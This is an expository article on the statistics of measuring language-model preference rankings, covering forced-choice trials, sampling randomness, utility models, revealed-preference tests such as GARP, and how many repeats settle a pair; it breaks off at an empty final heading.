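# How many trials it takes to establish a stable preference ranking in a language model

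## What is being ranked, and what counts as a trial

A language model's preference ranking lists options in the order in which the model tends to choose them. Evaluators repeatedly ask the model which of two options it would rather do, see or have, and work out the ranking from its answers. Researchers have ranked films, jokes, countries and moral dilemmas in this way.

The number of trials needed to establish a stable preference ranking depends on what "stable" means, because the word covers several claims and each needs its own evidence. If a model chooses one option over another 90% of the time, ten or twenty trials usually show which it prefers, but a 52 to 48 split takes thousands. Even ten thousand trials with one prompt don't show whether the order would hold with another wording, in another setting or on a real task.

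### One question, asked again

Take an invented case. An evaluator has a list of twenty tasks and wants to know which of them a model prefers. One of the prompts reads:

> Which of these two tasks would you prefer to do?
> A: Help a beginner find the bug in a short program.
> B: Copy out a list of 500 serial numbers.
> Answer with "A" or "B" only.

This is a forced choice, since the question asks the model to name one of two options. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, put almost the same question to eight models about pairs of films. They chose the format because developers train models to hedge when asked open questions about their opinions, and asking for a single letter leaves little room to hedge. The format also prevents the model from saying it has no preference, which is a problem when the two options are close. A trial is one such question,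 put to the model in a fresh context, with one recorded choice.

Ask again with exactly the same prompt and the answer may change. The model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then makes a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. If only the letters "A" and "B" are in play, with scores $z_A$ and $z_B$ and temperature $T$, the probability of "A" is

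$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)/T}}$$

If "A" scores 1 higher than the other letter, the model picks "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero. A model that reasons in writing before it answers also samples each token of its reasoning, so the score gap between the two letters can differ from one trial to the next.

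Setting the temperature to zero should remove all variation, and in practice it removes most of it. The rest comes from the hardware. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the same prompt can land in batches of different sizes, which can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds, so a different order can give a sum that differs in the last digit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) adds that this difference can flip the answer when the top two scores are nearly equal.

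Jee and Shaw's data fit that account. They repeated film pairs ten times each at temperature zero and counted how often the answers matched the majority answer for the pair. The average share of matching answers ranged from 0.959 to 1.000 across the eight models. Three models never changed an answer in 400 calls, and the changes in the others clustered in comparisons where the films' fitted scores were close. Batching also slightly shifts token probabilities at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the shift negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

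At temperature zero, the answer shows which letter has the higher score, but not by how much. A model that leans 51% towards the debugging task and one that leans 99% towards it would both answer "A" every time, so a hundred repeats would not tell them apart.

### Why every trial starts from an empty page

People who are asked the same question thirty times remember their earlier answers, and some repeat themselves to seem consistent while others vary their answers out of boredom. Starting a new conversation for each trial avoids this problem with a model, because earlier questions and answers are no longer in its context, the text it reads before answering. As long as the model and its settings stay the same, each trial is then a separate draw from the same probabilities, and the number of "A" answers follows the same distribution as the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

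That arithmetic fails when all the trials take place in one conversation. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question 30 times in fresh contexts and then 30 times in a row within one conversation, shuffling the options each time. When the question called for a random pick from four options, GPT-4o gave its favourite answer in 77% of the fresh trials and 29% of the turns in the conversation. On questions about opinions and preferences, the share fell from 89% to 68%. Vo and colleagues interpret an answer that persists through the long conversation as closer to a genuine preference, and one that fades as a bias. That interpretation is open to dispute, since a model that can see 29 earlier answers is responding to a different prompt from the one it saw at the start. Whether or not the interpretation is right, the 30 turns don't count as 30 separate trials.

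Changing the question between turns does not help either. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) fixed a model's first answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" at "Yes" or "No", then measured how much this changed its answer to a different question about the same thing. Across 3,600 question pairs and 22 models with openly available weights, the fixed answer shifted the next one, sometimes towards agreement and sometimes away from it. These were yes-or-no judgments, so they are only indirect evidence about choices between tasks, but an evaluator who asks all 190 task questions in one conversation has no good reason to expect earlier answers to leave later ones unaffected.

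Trials run in fresh contexts can still share a bias. A hundred repeats of the prompt above have the same wording, option order and labels, so any bias these introduce will affect all hundred. The results therefore describe the model's choices on that version of the prompt only.

### From answers to a ranking

In decision theory, $x \succ y$ means that a chooser prefers $x$ to $y$, and $x \sim y$ means that the chooser is indifferent between them. This preference relation is complete if one of $x \succ y$, $y \succ x$ or $x \sim y$ holds for every pair of options. It is transitive if $x \succ y$ and $y \succ z$ together always imply $x \succ z$. When both conditions hold for a finite list, the options form a ranking, with ties where the chooser is indifferent, and we can assign them numbers so that a higher number means a preferred option. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of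 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as scores of 300, 2 and 1.

A model that answers "A" seven times in ten does not fit this scheme directly, so evaluators work with the choice probability, the long-run share of trials in which the model picks one option over the other. By convention, the model prefers the option it picks more than half the time and is indifferent if it picks each exactly half the time. The choice probability can only be estimated from trials. Seven "A" answers in ten give an estimate of 0.7, but the true value could easily be 0.5. The choice probability also depends on the prompt and temperature, so evaluators who want a figure for the pair itself average over several prompts.

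The trials and statistics are the same whether or not the model wants or values anything, or has conscious experience. Jee and Shaw treat preferences as regularities in output and make no claim about inner dispositions. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use "preference" to mean only that the model behaves as if an ordering had produced its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) go further in *Utility Engineering*, arguing from the coherence of models' choices that value systems have emerged in them "in a meaningful sense".

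To get from many choice probabilities to one list, evaluators fit a utility model, which gives every option a score and predicts choices from the differences between scores. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each option $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}},\qquad \theta_i=\log \pi_i$$

so that the log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ equal the difference of the scores $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$. In the invented list, let debugging a program have strength 9, proofreading a cover letter strength 3 and copying serial numbers strength 1. Debugging then beats proofreading in 9/12 of trials, or 75%, and proofreading beats copying in 3/4, also 75%. The model has now committed itself on the remaining pair: debugging must beat copying in 9/10 of trials. An evaluator can go and check.

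The Thurstonian model puts the randomness into the options. Each time a choice comes up, every option $i$ draws a value from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the higher value wins. With independent draws,

$$P(i \succ j)=\Phi(d),\qquad d=\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}$$

$\Phi(d)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $d$. If debugging has a mean of 1.00 and proofreading a mean of 0.33, each with variance 0.5, the denominator is 1 and $\Phi(0.67)$ is about 0.75, the same as before. If both variances are 2 instead, the denominator doubles and the same gap in means gives a choice probability of only about 0.63. The extra parameter allows some options to be more erratic than others, which Bradley–Terry cannot represent with its one score per option.

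Both formulas assume that an option's score, or its distribution, stays the same whichever option it is compared with. Fitting software returns a ranking whether or not this assumption holds, so the ranking is no evidence that the choices followed a single order.

### Four numbers that all go by "number of trials"

Twenty tasks make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. In the invented list, the model has a strong preference in some pairs, picking debugging over copying in 90% of trials, and almost none in others, picking proofreading a cover letter over summarising a news article in 52%. The total number of trials is the number of pairs multiplied by the number of prompt wordings, option orders and repeats, so an evaluator who reports "thousands of trials" on this list could have divided them in very different ways. Chawla and colleagues, for example, compared every pair of 50 items under four prompt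 wordings and both option orders, with a fixed number of repeats, $M$, for each combination.

| Count | Chawla and colleagues | Invented task list |
|---|---|---|
| Options listed | 50 | 20 |
| Pairs compared | 1,225 | 190 |
| Variants per pair | 8 | 8 |
| Repeats per prompt | $M$ | 5 |
| Total for one model and one list | 9,800 × $M$ | 7,600 |

A variant is a trial on the same pair with a different option order, wording, label or answer format. Repeating a prompt reduces the uncertainty about how the model answers that prompt, while adding variants shows how far the choice depends on the prompt, including any habit of picking the first option. Testing more of the pairs links the options into one ranking and can reveal choices that contradict one another. Adding options has none of these benefits and increases the number of pairs to test. Doubling the list from 20 tasks to 40 raises it from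 190 to 780.

A budget of 1,520 trials is enough to test all 190 pairs of twenty tasks once in each of eight variants, or to test 19 pairs 80 times each in a single wording. Nineteen pairs are just enough to link the twenty tasks in a chain, with each task compared only with its neighbours. The resulting choice probabilities would look precise, but they could not show any violation of transitivity, because no three tasks in a chain are all compared with one another.

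A large total can also hide how few trials each pair received. Jee and Shaw collected 20,000 comparisons per model, but their 200 films make 19,900 possible pairs, so the average is about one trial per pair. Their procedure directed many of the comparisons at closely matched films, which is sensible for building a ranking but tells an evaluator little about any one pair.

### Four things "stable" can mean

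The weakest claim is stability under repetition, meaning that running the same procedure again gives the same result. That result can be a single answer or a whole ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of three models that never changed an answer when Jee and Shaw repeated film pairs. But when they ran the whole ranking procedure five times, its rankings agreed with one another less than any other model's, with an average rank correlation of 0.831 (1 means identical order, 0 no relation). This is probably because each run used its own selection of 4,000 comparisons and shuffled the option order, so giving identical answers to identical prompts did not guarantee identical rankings.

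A ranking is stable under changed wording if the order holds when the question is rephrased but keeps its meaning. Jee and Shaw asked four of the models which film they "prefer", which they "like more" and which is "closer to your taste", and the rankings correlated at 0.843 to 0.884 on average. When they asked instead which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings fell to about 0.3. This should not count as a failed repeat, since the question has changed. But whether a prompt is a new wording or a new question is a judgment, and the evaluator has to make it before seeing the results.

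Rankings can also be unstable across contexts and over time. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make their choices as part of a larger task, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post, and found that the task changed the rankings far more than paraphrase or temperature did. The model itself may also change without notice, because providers can put a new version behind an old name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. A ranking from March may then describe a model that nobody can query in June, however many times the trials were repeated.

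The most demanding sense covers both what the model says it would choose and what it does. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish stated preferences, which are found by asking, from revealed preferences, which are found by watching what a chooser does, and they mainly use the stated kind. The prompt about debugging and serial numbers also measures a stated preference, because the model answers with a letter and then does neither task. A separate experiment, with its own count of trials, would be needed to test whether the same model would favour the beginner's program if it were given both tasks and could divide its effort between them.

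## What a finite set of choices can refute and what it can confirm

Suppose a model's answers contain no randomness, so that it always picks the same one of any two tasks. In the invented list, it picks debugging over proofreading, proofreading over copying serial numbers, and copying over debugging. No strict ranking (a ranking without ties) fits this cycle, because whichever task an evaluator puts at the top, the model has picked another one over it. Three trials are therefore enough to rule out a strict ranking, and further answers cannot change that.

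Answers without a cycle don't prove that a model has a preference ranking. A model that has picked debugging over proofreading and proofreading over copying may still pick copying over debugging, which would create a cycle. For twenty tasks, testing each of the 190 pairs once settles whether there is a cycle, provided the evaluator already knows that the answers never change. But evaluators usually want to claim more, for example that the model will choose by the same order next week, or that a new task will fit into it. A twenty-first task adds twenty pairs, and the first 190 answers don't guarantee that the new answers will be consistent with a ranking.

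### How a ranking can survive a cycle

Even the cycle counts as a refutation only if the evaluator makes several assumptions, including that the model is never indifferent. A forced choice leaves no way to report a tie, so the model may answer "debugging" without preferring it. If the model ranks all three tasks equally, the cycle doesn't contradict that ranking. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that complete indifference is consistent with any set of choices.

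The model's preferences might also have changed between trials. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, notes that sufficiently unstable preferences can account for any data. Such a change is more plausible in a person than in a language model that starts each trial in a fresh context, though a provider may have replaced the model during the experiment.

The philosopher John Broome discusses a subtler way to explain away an apparent cycle in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers climbing to staying at home, because turning down the climb would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle if there are only three options, but Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down a climb is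 a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome. He then has four options, which he ranks from best to worst as home instead of Rome, Rome, climbing, and home instead of climbing.

This reply works against any data. If each of the twenty tasks counts as a different option depending on its rival, there are 380 options, each of which occurs in only one pair, so no cycle can arise. Broome proposes treating two descriptions as different options only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An evaluator needs such a rule before collecting any answers. Copying serial numbers is presumably the same task whether the prompt lists it first or second, while copying 500 numbers and copying 5,000 are different tasks. A cycle then means that at least one of three assumptions is false, namely that the model has a strict ranking, that its preferences stayed constant,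 or that the rule distinguishes the options correctly.

### When the answers are random

Randomness removes even this conditional refutation. Suppose a model picks debugging over proofreading, proofreading over copying, and debugging over copying, each in 70% of trials. Its tendencies follow one order. If an evaluator asks about each pair once, the answers still form a cycle with probability

$$0.7\times0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.3\times0.7=0.21$$

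Another model might differ only on the last pair, picking copying over debugging in 70% of trials. Its tendencies form a cycle, but asking about each of the three pairs once produces a cycle only 37% of the time and a consistent ranking the other 63%.

If every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, any finite set of answers could come from a model whose tendencies follow one order or from a model whose tendencies don't, so no number of trials can strictly prove or refute either case. An evaluator can only limit how often the procedure gives the wrong verdict. This applies both to tests on a single pair and to statistical tests of transitivity on repeated choices. The size of a test is the probability that it rejects a true hypothesis, and its power is the probability that it detects a departure of a stated magnitude from that hypothesis.

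### Budgets instead of pairs

Economists have dealt with the problem of indifference by observing how people spend a budget. Suppose a buyer chooses one bundle of goods when another was cheaper. The buyer could have bought the cheaper bundle and spent the change on something extra. If more is always better, the buyer must strictly prefer the chosen bundle to the cheaper one, rather than being indifferent between them.

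This example of a violation uses Echenique's figures, multiplied by ten, and goods from the invented list. A model has 10 credits to divide between debugging sessions and proofreading sessions. It can buy any quantity of either, and it chooses twice, at different prices.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a debugging session | 0.5 | 1 |
| Price of a proofreading session | 1 | 0.5 |
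| Bundle chosen | 4 debugging, 8 proofreading | 10 debugging, 0 proofreading |
| Cost of the bundle chosen | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the other row-mate bundle at these prices | 5 | 8 |

At the first prices, the model bought the mixed bundle although ten debugging sessions would have cost only 5 credits. At the second prices, it bought ten debugging sessions although the mixed bundle would have cost only 8. If more sessions are always better, these choices imply that each bundle is strictly better than the other, which is impossible.

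The general rule, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), covers longer chains. If $x^t$ is the bundle chosen at prices $p^t$, then $p^t\cdot x^s$ is what bundle $x^s$ would have cost at those prices. The choice reveals a preference for $x^t$ over $x^s$ if $p^t\cdot x^s\le p^t\cdot x^t$, and a strict preference if the inequality is strict. GARP forbids any chain of revealed preferences from one bundle to another if the last bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

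It is easy to see that anyone who maximises a utility function, with more always better, obeys GARP. Utility can never rise along such a chain, so a strict preference for the last bundle over the first would make the first bundle's utility higher than itself. The surprising half is the converse, which the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a short proof. If the purchases obey GARP, there are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$, one of each per observation, such that for every pair of observations

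$$u^s\le u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t)$$

From these numbers we can build a utility function:

$$U(x)=\min_t\left\{u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\right\}$$

Any bundle affordable at observation $t$ cost no more than $x^t$, so the term for $t$ makes its utility at most $u^t$, the utility of $x^t$ itself. Each choice therefore had the highest utility of any affordable bundle. For the table above, the inequalities would require $u^2\le u^1-5\lambda^1$ and $u^1\le u^2-2\lambda^2$. Adding them gives $0\le-5\lambda^1-2\lambda^2$, which no positive $\lambda^1$ and $\lambda^2$ satisfy.

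Using budgets replaces the assumption of no ties with the assumption that more is better, which may not hold for tasks. A model might well choose fewer sessions of copying serial numbers if it could. The goods also need to be divisible. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a buyer who pays 3 for one item when the other costs 2, then buys the other item when the prices swap. These choices violate GARP, but indifference could still explain them. A buyer who values both items equally and can buy only whole ones loses nothing by choosing the more expensive one, because the credit left over from choosing the cheaper one would buy nothing.

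### How large is the violation?

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so economists often also report Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, we ignore any comparison in which the rejected bundle would have cost more than a share $e$ of what the buyer spent, and lower $e$ from 1 until the remaining comparisons contain no violation. The index is the value of $e$ where the violations disappear. In the table, the rejected bundles would have cost 50% and 80% of the budget. Once $e$ drops below 0.8, we ignore the second comparison and the contradiction disappears, so the index is 0.8. Purchases that obey GARP have an index of 1.

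A score of 0.8 means that some utility function exists under which no bundle costing less than 80% of the budget would have been better than the chosen one. Many papers interpret it as a buyer wasting 20% of their income, but Echenique objects that the example doesn't support any single figure for waste. Buying both bundles at the second prices would cost 18 credits instead of 20, a saving of 10%, while buying each bundle at the other's prices would cost 13, a saving of 35%.

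The index is also a poor guide to how often choices go wrong. Echenique compares two invented buyers, Alice and Bob, who each switch between the same two sets of preferences. Alice uses one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both have an index of 0.8. An evaluator would need another measure to distinguish a model that gives one odd answer in ten from one that gives five.

### Language models with a budget

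In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at random prices, in each of four domains: risky assets, payments now or in a month, payments to itself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. They repeated each set of 25 decisions 100 times at temperature zero. In each domain, 81 to 95 of the 100 runs had no violations, and the index averaged 0.997 to 0.999. People who made the same decisions with the same wording averaged 0.963 to 0.985.

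Raising the temperature made little difference to the index, but rewording the prices lowered it. When the prompt stated how many points one unit cost, instead of how many units one point bought, the averages for the same budgets fell to 0.901 for risk and 0.698 for payments to a stranger. Asking the model to pick one of eleven bundles from the budget line, instead of naming its own, lowered the averages to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores also fell under these changes, though by less. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. Still, the drop shows a limit of the method, because near-perfect scores across 100 runs with one wording did not predict the scores when the same prices were stated differently.

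Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using GARP and similar conditions both to evaluate models and to train them. These conditions are attractive because a computer can generate the budgets and check the answers without anyone deciding which answers are right. By Afriat's theorem, GARP is both necessary and sufficient for utility maximisation, so a model that passes would also pass any other test of utility maximisation on the same data. Andrews would describe each budget in several ways and count inconsistent choices across descriptions as violations, which would catch the failure that Chen and colleagues found. He would also keep the model's role fixed within each batch, since there is no obvious reason why a model should have the same preferences when playing a grocery shopper as when playing an investor.

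Passing GARP shows only that some utility function fits the choices. Many others usually fit them too, and they can predict different choices from the next budget. Andrews adds that a model could be perfectly coherent and still pursue terrible goals. He also notes that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that with two goods, any data that violate GARP contain a violation between two choices, so the experiment could not reveal the longer cycles that three or more goods allow.

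### What a coin-flipper would pass

A pass is also weak evidence if a model choosing at random would probably have passed. In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking for this by simulating buyers who pick a random point on each budget line and counting how many violate GARP. Chen and colleagues did this for their 25 budgets and found that 99.9% of the simulated buyers violated it. Random choice is therefore very unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's scores.

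For forced choices between pairs, we can calculate the benchmark exactly. A list of $n$ options has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and so $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible patterns of answers. Each of the $n!$ strict rankings produces exactly one pattern, and all other patterns contain a cycle. If a coin decides every answer, the probability that the answers are transitive is

$$\frac{n!}{2^{\,n(n-1)/2}}$$

| Options | Pairs | Chance that a coin-flipper's answers are transitive |
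|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 in 10³⁹ |

An evaluator who tests three tasks and finds no cycle has learned almost nothing, since random choices would produce no cycle 75% of the time. Ten separate sets of three tasks are a better test, because random choices would avoid a cycle in all ten only 5.6% of the time. Random choices would always pass on the chain of nineteen pairs, because a chain cannot form a cycle.

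Random choice is easy to detect, but some mechanical rules pass the test. A buyer who spends half the budget on each good, whatever the prices, never violates GARP, because this rule maximises a simple utility function. The problem is worse with forced choices. If the evaluator always prints the task that comes earlier in its list as option A, and the model always answers "A", all 190 answers will perfectly fit a ranking that is just the order of the list. Shuffling the options for each pair makes this model's choices between tasks random, which the test can detect.

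Small, systematic departures are harder to detect. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) simulated buyers of four goods whose purchases departed from utility maximisation by a controlled amount, to find the smallest number of budgets at which a GARP test detected at least 90% of them. Small to moderate samples were enough for large departures, but small departures required large samples. A report that a model passed is therefore incomplete unless it also states how large a departure the test would probably have detected.

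### Confirmation as prediction

A finite set of choices can show that a ranking predicts most choices, but it can't prove that the ranking is exactly right. Suppose the evaluator draws pairs at random from a list of $n$ options, records $m$ answers, and finds a ranking that fits them all. How wrong could that ranking be?

Take any ranking that gets more than a share $\varepsilon$ of choices wrong. Each random trial has a chance greater than $\varepsilon$ of exposing it, so it survives $m$ trials with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are $n!$ rankings, so the probability that any bad one survives is at most $n!\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below $\delta$, the evaluator needs

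$$m\ge\frac{\ln n!+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With 500 options, $\ln n!$ is about 2,611. For 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, and the formula gives roughly 52,300 trials, or about 42% of the 124,750 pairs. For twenty tasks it gives 907, far more than the 190 trials that would cover every pair. For error-free choices, the bound is therefore useful only on lists of about 170 options or more.

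This argument doesn't assume that the model's choices are transitive. If the answers to 52,300 randomly drawn pairs all fit one ranking, the evaluator can be confident that the ranking predicts at least 95% of choices on pairs drawn in the same way, but the remaining choices may still contain cycles. The wrong predictions may also cluster; for example, a ranking could be 95% accurate overall but little better than chance on the closest pairs.

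Nearly all of those trials are needed because the evaluator chooses among $500!$ rankings after seeing the answers. If the evaluator fixes the ranking first and then draws new pairs, the term $\ln n!$ disappears, and 59 correct predictions in a row support the same claim of 95% accuracy with 95% confidence.

Random answers greatly increase the number of trials needed, because no ranking will fit them all. The evaluator then has to estimate the share of answers that a ranking predicts. Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 523,000 trials are enough to estimate this share to within five percentage points for all the rankings of 500 options at once. About 740 are enough for one ranking fixed in advance. Both figures are worst-case guarantees, so real data may need fewer trials.

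Learning theory's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how easily rankings can fit whatever answers come in, and it is less crude than counting rankings. For preferences, it is the size of the largest set of pairs on which every possible pattern of answers fits some preference in the family. For strict rankings of $n$ options, it is $n-1$. With twenty tasks, any answers on the chain of nineteen pairs fit some ranking, but any set of twenty pairs contains a loop, and no ranking fits answers that run around it.

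*Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) applies a basic theorem of learning theory to preferences: a family of preferences is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that, for any error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ above zero, some finite number of random trials is enough, whatever the distribution of the questions. That number is proportional to $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Rankings of a fixed list are learnable, but their VC dimension grows with the length of the list, so no finite number of trials is enough for a list of unlimited length.

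### Where more data does not help

This problem is severe for utility functions over bundles, because there are infinitely many bundles. In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018) distinguish between rationalising past choices, which means finding a utility function that fits them, and learning to predict the next ones. Afriat's theorem guarantees that such a function exists for any data that obey GARP. But Zadimoghaddam and Roth also report a 2006 proof by Beigman and Vohra that, if any utility function that rises with quantity is allowed, no method can guarantee useful predictions from any finite number of purchases, because functions that fit the same past purchases can still differ on the next ones.

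Prediction becomes possible again when the family of utility functions is narrower. Zadimoghaddam and Roth show that linear utilities, in which every unit of a good adds a fixed value, are learnable. If a buyer takes more of one good at a price of 3 than of another at a price of 2, the first must be worth at least one and a half times as much per unit, and each purchase further narrows the range of possible ratios. For $n$ goods, on the order of $n^2\ln(n^2/\delta)/\delta$ observations are enough, where $\delta$ is both the permitted error rate and the permitted chance of failure.

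Gauthier and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that small changes in prices or income cause only limited changes in what the buyer chooses. With enough random budgets, any choice rule that meets this assumption and fits the data must be close to the buyer's real one, so a buyer who is far from maximising utility will probably fail the test. In the general form of this guarantee, with four goods, halving the size of the departure from utility maximisation that an evaluator wants to detect raises the sufficient number of observations more than a hundredfold. The guarantee also depends on knowing how sharply choices can respond to prices, which the researchers admit may be hard to find out.

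Chambers and colleagues show that an evaluator can recover a preference from noisy choices between pairs under fairly weak conditions. The evaluator draws pairs at random and selects, from a set of permitted preferences, the one that disagrees with the fewest answers. With more data, this estimate approaches the true preference, provided that the chooser picks the better option more than half the time and that the permitted preferences are continuous and leave no region of indifference. The evaluator doesn't need to know how often the chooser makes mistakes. But the result covers options that have close neighbours, such as sums of money or lotteries, so it doesn't cover a list of twenty tasks, which have no such neighbours.

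Recovering a utility function is harder still, because many functions represent the same choices. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) do this for uncertain payments of money, where more money in every outcome is always better. We have no similar rule for ranking tasks. Their finite-sample guarantees also require the probability of choosing the better option to stay above one half by some fixed margin. In the invented list, the probability of choosing proofreading over summarising is 52%, so the margin is only two percentage points, and the number of trials needed grows as the margin shrinks.

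## How many repeats settle a single pair

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the prompt about debugging and copying serial numbers $n$ times, each time in a fresh context, and the model picks debugging with the same choice probability $p$ on every trial. To show that the model prefers debugging, the evaluator has to rule out $p=0.5$. The number of trials this takes depends almost entirely on how far $p$ is from 0.5.

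### How the split sets the number of trials

The share of debugging answers varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an indifferent model this is $0.5/\sqrt n$, and the share lands more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half in about 5% of experiments. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore indicates a preference, in either direction, when the share is at least $0.98/\sqrt n$ from one half.

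Now suppose that $p$ really is above one half and the evaluator wants 80% power. A normally distributed share exceeds a threshold 80% of the time if the threshold sits 0.842 standard deviations below the mean, so we need

$$\frac12+\frac{0.98}{\sqrt n}=p-0.842\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives

$$n=\left(\frac{0.98+0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

| Choice probability | Trials needed | Answers on one side that reach the 5% level |
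|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 47 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 194 | 112 |
| 0.55 | 783 | 420 |
| 0.52 | about 4,900 | 2,520 |

For splits closer than about 70 to 30, $2/(p-0.5)^2$ is a good approximation of the number of trials needed. Halving the distance between $p$ and 0.5 quadruples that number. In the invented list, debugging against copying, where $p$ is 0.9, needs about ten trials. Proofreading against summarising, where $p$ is 0.52, needs nearly five hundred times as many.

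Under the same square-root law, each extra trial helps less than the one before. Pollet and Little (2017) simulated forced-choice experiments with 30 to 120 people and found that going from 2 trials per person to 8 mattered much more than going from 28 to 34.

### Small samples, counted exactly

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for ten trials, but with so few we can count the outcomes instead. An indifferent model gives five identical answers with probability $2\times(1/2)^5=6.25\%$, so it takes six unanimous answers, at 3.1%, to reach the 5% level. The factor of 2 is needed because the evaluator would have been just as impressed by a run of answers for copying. The evaluator can legitimately drop it only if they named the expected favourite before the first trial.

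| Trials | Answers needed on one side | Chance that an indifferent model gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | – |
| 6 | 6 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 8 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.1% |
| 12 | 10 | 3.9% |
| 20 | 15 | 4.1% |

Eight out of ten answers for the same option are not enough to establish a preference, because a model with no preference would produce a split at least that lopsided 11% of the time. It would produce a split of seven to three or more lopsided 34% of the time.

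The figure of ten trials for $p=0.9$ is also slightly too low, because counting gives a power of 74%, just under the target. Eleven trials lower the power to 70%, since the evaluator then needs ten answers on one side. Twelve trials raise it to 89%, so an evaluator who expects a 90 to 10 split should run twelve.

Ten trials are too few to measure weaker preferences reliably. (Mazeika and colleagues used ten samples per prompt in *Utility Engineering*.) If $p$ is 0.6, the test detects the preference less than 5% of the time. When it does report one, at least 90% of the observed choices favor one side, so the evaluator either badly overstates a mild preference or, in about one such case in thirty, gets its direction wrong. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) warn in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that, in general, even significant estimates from small samples may be exaggerated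 or have the wrong sign.

### What unanimous answers show

If all ten answers are "debugging", the evaluator knows the direction of the preference but little about its strength. A model that chooses debugging with probability $p$ does so $n$ times in a row with probability $p^n$. A one-sided 95% interval excludes values of $p$ for which this is below 5%, so its lower limit is $0.05^{1/n}$. For ten out of ten, that limit is only 0.74. It rises to 0.90 for thirty out of thirty and 0.97 for a hundred out of a hundred.

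The rule of three gives nearly the same limits without a calculator. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$ when $p$ is near 1, solving $p^n=0.05$ gives

$$1-p\approx\frac3n$$

An evaluator who has seen no exception in $n$ trials can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than $3/n$ of all answers. To claim that the model picks debugging at least 99% of the time, the evaluator needs about 300 unanimous trials. For ten unanimous trials, the rule gives a lower limit of 0.70 on the rate at which the model picks debugging, a little below the exact limit of 0.74.

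One mismatch in ten answers brings the lower bound on $p$ down to 0.61. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* asked each multiple-choice question ten times and called a model sure of its answer if at least nine of the ten matched, treating this as equivalent to a success rate of 0.99. A model with that rate does pass nearly every time, but a model that gives its most common answer only 80% of the time still passes 38% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence of 0.99.

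The pass rates are still useful for comparing models and settings. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct passed on 79% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 50% at 1.0. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 passed on 98% at 0.3 and 94% at 1.0. These are older models and the questions have right answers, so an evaluator can't use the figures to predict pass rates for choices between tasks, where many pairs may be close.

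### Near-ties and indifference

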